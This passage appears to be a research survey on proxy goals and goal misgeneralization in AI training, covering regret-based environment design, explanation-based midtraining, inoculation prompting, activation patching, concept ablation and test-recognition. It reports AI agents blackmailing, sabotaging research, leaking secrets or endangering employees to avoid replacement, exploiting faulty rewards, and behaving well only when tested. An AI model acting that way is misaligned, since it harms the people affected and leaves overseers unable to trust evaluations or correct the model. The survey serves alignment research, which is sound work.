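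With domain randomization, the mice needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in the corner task and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish task. With fewer, they did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. The regret-based methods generally worked with smaller shares because they selected distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the mix. In the corner task, all of them succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL did best when it used the exact maximum reward for each level, which a program calculated by solving the maze. This version was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

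### How many distinguishing cases are enough?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. They did not test smaller shares. This and the maze results suggest that a modest number of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy is often enough, but the number depends on the task. In the experiment with unneeded web searches, for example, the shortcut persisted when 20% of the cued questions were counterexamples and disappeared at 30%.

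The theorem about ordinary training offers a partial explanation. Whether it rules out the proxy goal depends on how the share of distinguishing levels compares with ε, the gap between the policy's average reward and the maximum. Training that gets closer to the maximum should therefore need fewer such levels to rule it out. In the dish task, training for much longer made domain randomization slightly more robust, but the small effect suggests that other factors matter too.

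Developers who already know what a distinguishing level looks like can add enough such levels to the training mix without estimating regret. Regret is most useful when developers can generate a wide variety of levels but don't know which ones matter.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Outside simple mazes, nobody knows the highest reward a level allows. The researchers therefore also tested a practical estimate, which is the highest reward the agent has earned on a level minus its current average on that level. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

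The estimate fails if the agent never finds a good result. Suppose a level has three chests worth 1 point each, and a mouse spends so long collecting keys that it only ever opens one. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, but the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary then passes over the kind of level the mouse needs. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility made this worse, because the biased estimates led it further astray.

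*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route to the goal. Regret estimates based on the best result so far require at least one success, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Another common estimate gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, but on hard levels the agent tends to do worse than expected. Replay methods also failed in larger mazes, because random generation seldom produced the difficult levels they needed.

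Their alternative estimates regret from the agent's own predictions of future reward. Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 0.3 at the start of a level and 0.8 after a few moves, then wanders off. If the predictions are accurate, the moves have predictable effects, and delay carries no penalty, then a better policy could have earned at least 0.8 from the start. So the regret is at least 0.5, even if the agent never reached the goal. This estimate improved every method they tested. It worked especially well in larger mazes when they combined it with a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it.

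Mead and colleagues wanted agents to solve harder levels, and their estimate may be less suited to finding proxy goals. The predictions come from a critic, which can also depend on a proxy. The CoinRun critic, for example, did not respond to the coin, so its predictions would not have risen as the agent passed one in the middle of a level. Mead and colleagues also score any level the agent has never solved as zero, to exclude impossible levels. This rule would also exclude any maze in which a mouse never went for the cheese.

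### Building the situations and getting the reward right

The researchers state that the guarantee depends on two assumptions: developers can build distinguishing situations for training, and the reward is correct in those situations. They point out that simulators and learned models of the world can already generate a wide range of situations. Building distinguishing situations is easier for mazes than for an agent that handles customer complaints. To expose the goal of closing cases, developers would need to include some simulated customers whose cases the agent could close without solving the problem.

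The reward would also have to penalize closing those cases. If a reward model gave every closed case a high score, the agent's estimated regret would be low in the situations that mattered. The researchers acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in rare situations, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in those situations.

A faulty reward could make the search counterproductive. Regret is high wherever some other policy would score much better, even if that policy would do so by exploiting an error in the reward model. The adversary would then select levels where the agent could learn to exploit the error, as the simulated robot did when it learned to spin. The researchers expect their approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary can find or create rare situations more effectively, but it would also be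 better at finding levels where the reward is wrong.

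## Does explaining the reasons to a model work better than causal methods?

If developers cannot build situations where the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to different behavior, they can instead state the intended reason in the training text. The demonstrations and rewards can still fit both goals, as long as the text changes which one the model learns.

### Explanations for an ambiguous reward

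In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tried this with agents in a simulated room. The agents earned reward for picking the odd one out among several objects. During training, the right object always had a unique color, shape and texture, so the reward didn't show which feature mattered. Some agents also had to predict short explanations of their choices. In each training run, the explanations mentioned only one of the three features.

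In the test, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by color, the simplest feature. Agents trained with explanations chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time, even though all the agents had been trained with the same reward and the test included no explanations. Neither causal adjustment nor invariance could have produced this result.

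### The same cheese, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. The method trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, after pretraining and before fine-tuning.

In the simplest experiment, the demonstrations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from liking affordable things, liking American things, or just liking certain cheeses. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was first trained on documents that gave affordability as the reason, and another on documents that gave American values. Both were then trained on the same cheese demonstrations. The first copy then preferred more affordable options in areas such as art and transportation, and the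 second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

In terms of the lemma about ambiguous goals, the training strategy is no longer indifferent between the goals, because the documents favor one of them even though they add no situations that distinguish them. The evidence on how strongly the documents favor that goal is mixed.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They point out that documents in praise of American things might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. If the documents really change what the model learns from the demonstrations, then

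(effect of documents with cheese demonstrations) − (effect of documents without them) > 0.

Across twelve comparisons (six models, two values each), the difference was clearly positive in six, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model showed a positive difference for American values (+0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04).

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

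The best-known results come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had found that Claude sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by acting unethically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three tests, where the agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or word fragment.

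| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical deliberation | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude explained what it would recommend and why. The AI faced no dilemma and took no actions. Yet training on these data worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on the advice data did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct.

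Training on scenarios like the tests had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained that way, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned, in part, to recognize that type of scenario.

The stated reasons may not account for the whole drop from 15% to 3%, because the two sets of responses were not counterfactual pairs. To get the deliberation, Kutasov and colleagues sampled new responses under extra instructions, for example to be transparent or to defer to human judgment, and removed the instructions before training. (A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, calls this rewriting the responses.) The new responses may have differed from the old ones in tone and care as well as in their reasons.

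The same question applies to the advice data. As a final step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes its intended values and character. Misconduct was 19% without that step and 1% with it. The quality of the answers clearly mattered a great deal, but the rewriting changed many things at once. A cleaner test would delete only the deliberation from the better responses.

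Li and colleagues also tested their documents on agents that could leak company secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Training on the documents and then on demonstrations reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on demonstrations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. But with many more of these demonstrations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, so explanations may help partly by reducing the number of demonstrations needed.

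They also compared a spec that only stated rules with two longer versions, one with more detailed rules and one that explained the values behind the rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

### When a few examples disagree

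Baines and colleagues tested how well such documents hold up against contrary examples. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which sets qualifications and shares out the work fairly, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about either charter-following or profit-maximizing dispatchers. All copies then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both goals favored the same crew.

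When the goals later conflicted, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one with profit documents maximized profit 92% of the time. So the documents determined which goal each model usually followed. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favored the opposite goal, charter-following fell to 13% and profit-maximizing to 46%.

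A few situations that distinguished the intended reasons from other reasons had more influence than everything else in training. Similarly, in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what the agent learned. Such situations help developers only if the feedback in them is right, because a few errors could cancel the effect of a long explanation.

Baines and colleagues also reproduced Li and colleagues' agent tests, in which the documents gave more protection. The released models had misconduct rates of 3% and 11%, close to the published figures. When 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 showed bad conduct, the misconduct rate of the model with the documents rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without them. When 20% did, the model with the documents returned to the misconduct rate it had before any of this training.

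### Knowing the reason without acting on it

A model can learn to state a reason without acting on it. After training on the 2% of contrary demonstrations, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. To see what its choices depended on, Baines and colleagues varied the price of the crew the charter favored. The model trained only on ambiguous demonstrations kept choosing that crew as the price rose. The model trained with contrary demonstrations chose it less and less, so price had become one of its reasons.

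Charter documents also had less effect on behavior after reinforcement learning. In a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, they raised charter-following by 34 points after training on ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was not applying them.

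Kutasov and colleagues saw the opposite in a small Claude model, which kept its gains from documents through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded the conduct the documents described. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect explanations to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if the training tasks encourage this.

### Evidence from other developers

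A developer that designs both the training and the tests may unintentionally tune the training to the tests, so results from other companies are especially useful. The closest thing to a replication of both methods is Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and on conversations that displayed them. Its four tests included scenarios like Anthropic's, but also agents under pressure to meet a performance target and an automated auditor that pushed the model to violate its traits over five turns.

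The conversations improved behavior on all four tests, with gains from mild to significant, and the documents improved it on most of them. The documents took many weeks to get right, and early versions badly damaged the model's abilities. Models also learned to list the intended traits before they reliably showed them.

Explanatory data can introduce proxies of their own. To teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, the researchers wrote examples in which a request was unclear and the model asked a question. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". The data contained too few clear requests for the model to learn to ask only when a request was unclear. Google DeepMind now has a language model look for recurring patterns in such data before training, which can reveal a proxy that nobody had thought of.

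OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs behaving well and why they did so. They trained another copy on texts about AIs behaving badly. After reasoning training, the copies still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores on agent tests were about the same. This suggests that reading about good behavior is not enough, though it is a weaker test of the methods above because the models never saw demonstrations of good conduct after the documents.

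Few results cover agents outside test scenarios. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its original blackmail test, but acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions elsewhere. It has also published examples of Claude taking unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Some of the improvement could come from models recognizing the tests, and OpenAI notes that documents about AI misconduct might make models more likely to do so.

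A model might also recognize the documents as an attempt to shape it, and pretend to comply. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, its authors replied that they normally apply the method before a model has learned that it is an AI assistant. They granted that a capable model might later work out that the documents were synthetic, and thought that more realistic documents would help. However, their agent tests used models that had already been trained as assistants.

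### Describing the proxy in words

Instructions can also directly target a model's reliance on a proxy. *Inoculation prompting* asks for the unwanted behavior during training and leaves the request out afterward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance was positive, and no other review was. During training, they added an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance. They then tested the model without the instruction on data where the correlation was reversed. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation.

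A plausible explanation is that training changes a model only where its answers differ from the targets. With the instruction, the model already rates reviews that mention ambiance higher, so training puts less pressure on it to adopt that preference in its ordinary behavior. Consistent with this, the instructions that made the untrained model rely most on ambiance also protected best against this (a correlation of 0.90).

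The instruction has to name the right proxy. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse. Wording can matter too. In an experiment on sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined inoculation prompting with documents explaining that AIs give harmful answers only in a special context, marked by an invented token. They then trained a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice with the token present. Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model trained the same way without the documents. The effect was not reliable in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the special context could bring the bad behavior back. Ordinary inoculation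 prompting worked at least as well.

### What each approach requires

The studies of Claude and of model specs do not show whether explanations work better than causal methods on the same task, because they compare explanations with plain demonstrations instead. Explanations and causal methods do need different information.

| Approach | What developers must supply | Can it help if the proxy is always right in the original data? |
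|---|---|---|
| Causal adjustment | A record of the proxy for each example | No |
| Invariance | Environments where the proxy's strength varies | No |
| Counterfactual examples | Edits to the intended feature or the proxy | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | The proxy in words | Yes |
| Explanations | The intended reason in words | Yes |

Explanations have a clear advantage when nobody has thought of the proxy. A developer who wants an agent to solve customers' problems can say so without foreseeing that it might aim to close cases instead. But the model has to understand the explanation and connect it to its own behavior, which rules out most image classifiers. Causal adjustment doesn't require the model to understand anything, and its assumptions are at least explicit.

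### Combining them

Distinguishing examples and explanations can cover different parts of a goal. Baines and colleagues trained models on demonstrations that followed the charter even when this cost more, but the demonstrations depended on only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models with and without charter documents learned those five equally well. On the other two clauses, the documents raised GLM's adherence from 19% to 53% and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them.

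Demonstrations can also make a model less likely to follow the parts of an explanation they leave out. In a second experiment, documents described an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and the demonstrations used only four of them. As GLM trained on more demonstrations, its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. The model may have learned that the missing rules did not apply, much as incomplete counterfactual edits can teach a classifier to ignore part of the intended feature.

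Another combination uses explanations to decide what to edit. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) uses one model to select the words that seem to justify a label and a second model to replace them with words that support a different label. Models trained on the edited data picked out better justifications. No person has to state a reason, but as with iFlip, if the first model relies on a proxy, the second can edit the wrong words.

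Lampinen and colleagues went furthest by using explanations to teach agents to run experiments. In each episode, only one of color, shape and texture determined the reward, and the agent had to find out which. It had three practice rounds with a wand that could change one feature of one object. The final round had no wand and was worth ten times as much. Agents trained on reward alone never learned the task. Agents that also learned to predict explanations, such as that a choice was wrong because shape mattered, learned to use the wand to find the right feature and usually succeeded in the final round. However, they had only three features to test, and the reward revealed which one mattered.

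## How can anyone tell which reason a model acts on?

Lampinen and colleagues' agents found out which feature mattered by changing one feature at a time and seeing what happened to the reward. Researchers can test a trained model in much the same way. They change one feature of an input, hold the rest fixed, and measure how the output changes. If f(x) is the model's output for an input x, the average effect of a feature is the average over many inputs of

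f(x with the feature) − f(x without it).

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, so it helps to count how often the output changes as well.

### What a behavioral test covers

A clear effect shows that the model depends on the feature, if the edit changed nothing else. For example, adding a web-index label to math problems caused needless searches. Finding no effect is less informative. The test may measure the wrong output, as when forced-choice tests missed biases that appeared in free text. More importantly, the result covers only the features that someone thought to vary. A researcher who varied the enemies, obstacles and scenery in CoinRun, but always left the coin at the right-hand end, would have found nothing wrong with the agent.

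Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of features. Suppose a model gives in to a wrong answer only if the user both claims to be an expert and sounds upset. Adding just one of these features to a neutral prompt has no effect. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are only 20 single changes to test, but 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total.

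### Predicting choices in new conditions

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an agent's past behavior reveals about its choices in new conditions. Its assumptions favor the observer: the agent always picks the action it expects to yield the most utility, the observer knows what that utility is, and the agent's beliefs about its actions are correct in the training environment. However, the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about other environments.

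In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Low | No | No |

B works for three types and A for two, so the system chooses B. Now suppose all patients start taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Types 1 and 4 already had high blood pressure, so nothing changes for them. But the training data don't show how the other three types respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is high. One system might predict that B would now help 80% of patients and A 20%, while another might predict that B would help 40% and A 80%. Both predictions fit the training data perfectly, so the two systems behave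 identically until patients start taking the new drug, when the second system switches to A.

The range of possible beliefs is easy to work out. Among all patients, 40% have high blood pressure and recover with B, and 20% have high blood pressure and recover with A, which gives B a known advantage of 0.2. The other 60% of patients could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6. B's total advantage is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, and an observer cannot tell which treatment the system will prefer. When the system has no other information about the patient, past behavior rules out A only if

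P(recovers and high pressure, with B) − P(recovers and high pressure, with A) > 1 − P(high pressure).

The right side is the share of training cases that did not meet the new condition. If 90% of patients in training had high blood pressure, and B cured 80% of them while A cured 30%, the left side would be 0.45 and the right side 0.1, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. Watching the system in more environments also narrows the range. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, they can't rule anything out from past behavior.

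A proxy goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the system pursues its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers. Bellot and colleagues can say only that B's advantage by that measure is between −0.64 and 0.82. Without any assumption about how this measure relates to actual recovery, the range is −1 to 1, which includes every possible value.

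### Copying an activation into another run

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and the work of Bellot and colleagues both concern what behavior alone can reveal or teach. Researchers can also read and change every number inside a network, but reading alone is not enough. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) points out that a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, can show that information is present but not that the network uses it.

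To test whether the network uses the information, researchers apply an intervention to the activations. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the model on one input, the source, and save an activation from a chosen place in the network.
2. Run the model on another input, the base, but replace the activation in that place with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network finish its computation, and compare the output with the ordinary output for the base.

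In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce "Paris" in the second run. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information must be elsewhere.

Interchange interventions can also test a complete explanation of how a model works. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think that one group of activations holds the sum of the first two. If they are right, copying this group from the source 4 + 5 + 6 to the base 1 + 2 + 3 should replace the base's first sum, 3, with 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to define when a simple explanation is faithful to a network. Roughly,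 changing a variable in the explanation must have the same result as changing the corresponding part of the network. Exact agreement is rare, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the share of input pairs for which the two results agree.

The same test could show whether a model relies on a proxy. If researchers copy the activations that represent a scanner mark into the run for an unmarked X-ray, and the predicted risk of pneumonia rises, the prediction depends on the mark. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks to give the output that the explanation predicts after each swap, which requires developers to know the right explanation in advance.

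### What a swap can miss

Networks often have more than one component that does the same job. Suppose two components each pass on a user's opinion, and the output is 1 if the model follows it and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers can remove one component's information from a run with the opinion, or add it to a run without the opinion.

| How the components work | Effect of removing one | Effect of adding one |
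|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 |

Someone who only removed components would conclude in the first case that neither matters, and someone who only added them would conclude the same in the second. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that redundancy alone can cause such disagreements between the two tests.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the difference between the two measurements equals an interaction effect, which is how much a component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the network. They ranked the attention heads of several language models by both measurements. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts,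 the correlation fell as low as 0.10. The choice of prompts to compare can therefore change which components look important.

Interactions also make it hard to predict the effect of changing several components at once. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, researchers identified 26 attention heads that help work out which of two people receives something in a sentence. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads hurt the model's performance less than replacing those of just those 26. The model also has backup heads that take over when the main ones are disabled, and tests of single heads tend to miss the backups.

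*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other risks. A copied activation may carry several correlated variables, or put the network in a state that no real input would produce. An explanation may also hold only for a narrow set of inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that the score from such a test is an average over the interventions that researchers ran, so they still have to choose the right cases even when they look inside the network.

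### Removing a concept during training

If researchers can find the direction in a network's activations that represents a proxy, they can try to stop training from using it. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, found that it largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as confounding, because the dataset builder's intentions determine both the task and the persona in which the examples are written, so the model learns both.

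Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. Fein and colleagues applied the same projection to finished reward models. For an activation h and a direction v of any length, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) gives it as

h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v.

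For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). CAFT removes the direction v during training, so the model cannot use it to lower its loss and has to learn the task another way.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. The two versions of CAFT find candidate directions in different ways, but both need labels to identify the unwanted concept. GRASP is Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method.

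| Training method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Success at the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The principal-components version of CAFT prevented most of the misalignment, while the sparse-autoencoder version prevented less than half of it. Both made the model worse at its task. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap between CAFT and GRASP. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that deleting a concept is too drastic, because the model may also need it for legitimate purposes, and that the aim should be to keep training from creating a new dependence on it.

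GRASP fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single direction in how its weights changed. It then restarts the fine-tuning and subtracts this direction from every update. Nobody has to name the proxy, but the method assumes that the proxy produces the strongest consistent change and that the task's own effect is spread over many directions, so, like Just Train Twice, it depends on the proxy standing out. GRASP was only partly successful on a more natural dataset. Training on mostly right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, and GRASP reduced this to 39.7%.

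*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the removal of activations more directly. Before any fine-tuning on harmful advice, Nadaf had an ordinary chat model read identical answers after descriptions of a reckless speaker and a cautious one, then compared the activations to find the relevant directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model also completely lost the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the method may have blocked its ability to act as a bad adviser at all, rather than just keeping that behavior from spreading to other topics.

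Nadaf also removed the directions from the weight updates, as GRASP does, but this had no effect, probably because Nadaf took the directions from activations, while GRASP takes them from the weight changes themselves. The directions through which a model expresses a concept may differ from those through which training changes it.

A direction found in one model can be the wrong one to remove from another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which became more misaligned. Blocking the wrong concept can also harm a model's performance. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), someone first had to decide which features were related to artifacts in the data and which to mortality. Blocking the artifact features improved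 the model's predictions of which patients would die, while blocking the same number of mortality features made them worse.

Longer training can also undo the correction. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction they had found using labels, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had learned to represent the persona in other directions. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which penalizes the growth of selected internal features, reports a similar return of misalignment after prolonged training. Once training has pushed against a direction, a low reading in that direction is therefore weaker evidence that the model no longer uses the concept.

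### Predicting what training will change

A less ambitious goal is to predict the side effects of training before it starts. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They used two training methods to train four language models to follow one value at a time, then measured how this changed the models' support for the other values. If support for a value rises from 60% to 80% of test cases, they score the change as 0.5, because training has closed half the gap to 100%.

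To predict these scores, they gave the original model pairs of responses that supported or opposed a value, and took the average difference in its activations as a representation of that value. The more similar the representations of two values, the more training on one should increase support for the other. The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects. Predictions based on written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05, so how similar two values sound is a poor guide to how training will connect them. The highest possible correlation for this kind of method was 0.89. (It cannot reach 1 because similarity works the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect kindness more than the reverse.)

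A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. Predictions this accurate could help a developer decide which side effects to test for, but they would not justify skipping the tests. The method also predicts changes only in values that someone has listed. It has not been tested on the harder problem of telling which of two goals a model will learn from data that fit both.

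Li, Dai and colleagues report a stronger correlation for emergent misalignment. The trained model's answers were less misaligned on test prompts that were further from the harmful training data, measured in the original model's activations. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is not comparable with 0.45, because they averaged scores over groups of similar prompts, which removes noise, and used the layer that gave the strongest correlation. The result suggests that tests on prompts close to the training data are the most likely to reveal this kind of problem, and that good results on either close or distant prompts should not be assumed to carry over to other prompts.

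### Training itself as a proxy

The hardest proxy to test for is the difference between training and deployment. A model that can tell the two apart could learn either "behave well" or "behave well during training", and both earn the same reward on every training example. Developers can make training more realistic, but by definition, no training example comes from real deployment. Causal adjustment fails because it needs examples from both conditions, and invariance fails because every environment is a training environment. In Bellot and colleagues' inequality, the share of training cases that met the new condition, here deployment, is zero, so past behavior alone cannot rule out any choice.

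In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this problem. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", before the same set of multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on examples of two policies. One answered correctly after label A and refused after label B, and the other did the reverse. The fine-tuned model followed each policy about half the time.

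Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning only on questions with label A. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training had selected the policy that did best on label A, and that policy happened to refuse on label B. The model had not lost any knowledge of science, since the questions were identical. The same pattern appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

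Their mathematical analysis treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average training reward of rᵢ. Each weight depends on an adjustable score, and training changes that score at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture).

Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. Their scores then change at rates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. Training suppresses the third policy, as it should, but it also raises the first policy's score faster than the second's, although both earn the same reward. If the first behaves well only in training and the second behaves well everywhere, the bad policy's weight grows relative to the good one's only because it was larger at the start. Once the third policy has disappeared, the other two scores stop changing, so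 further training does not correct this.

Frequent retraining on recent data may not solve the problem either. In another experiment, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on questions labeled 2025 and then on questions labeled 2026 improved accuracy for those years, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put these policies into the model and marked each situation with an obvious label. Their experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can select such a policy when it is already present, but they don't show how often ordinary training creates one. The mechanism doesn't require the model to plan or to intend any deception.

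### When a model recognizes a test

Real models may not need a label to tell artificial tests from real use. Barzdukas and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can distinguish the two, including Anthropic's reports on its own models. They also cite an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt and Alexa Pan, who argue that this ability seriously undermines alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and seems to have come from training on such tests. That would fit Kutasov and colleagues' results, in which training on scenarios like the tests had a narrower effect than other methods.

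A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, which happens in a share r of tests, and otherwise misbehaves at the same rate m as in deployment. The test then shows a misconduct rate of

(1 − r) × m.

Suppose the observed rate is 0.5%. If the model never recognizes a test, the rate in deployment is also 0.5%, but if it recognizes 95% of tests, the rate in deployment is 10%. If it recognizes every test, the observed rate is zero whatever m is. Developers therefore need an estimate of r to interpret a good score. They can look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Similarly, models trained with BCT often stopped mentioning cues that still affected their answers.

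Developers can also compare behavior on pairs of tasks that differ only in how much they resemble a test. A difference in behavior would be strong evidence that the model's good behavior depends on being tested. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may be responding to signs of a test that appear in both versions. Replaying real conversations removes many of these signs. Some remain when the model is an agent, because its actions in a replay have no real consequences and the simulated responses may look artificial.

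Interchange interventions could check directly whether a model's conduct depends on distinguishing tests from real use, without requiring a perfectly realistic test. If researchers found activations that differ between tests and recorded real use, they could swap them between runs and see whether the model's conduct changed. If it didn't, a backup component could still be carrying the same information. The recordings would also have to include the kind of situation in which the model misbehaves.
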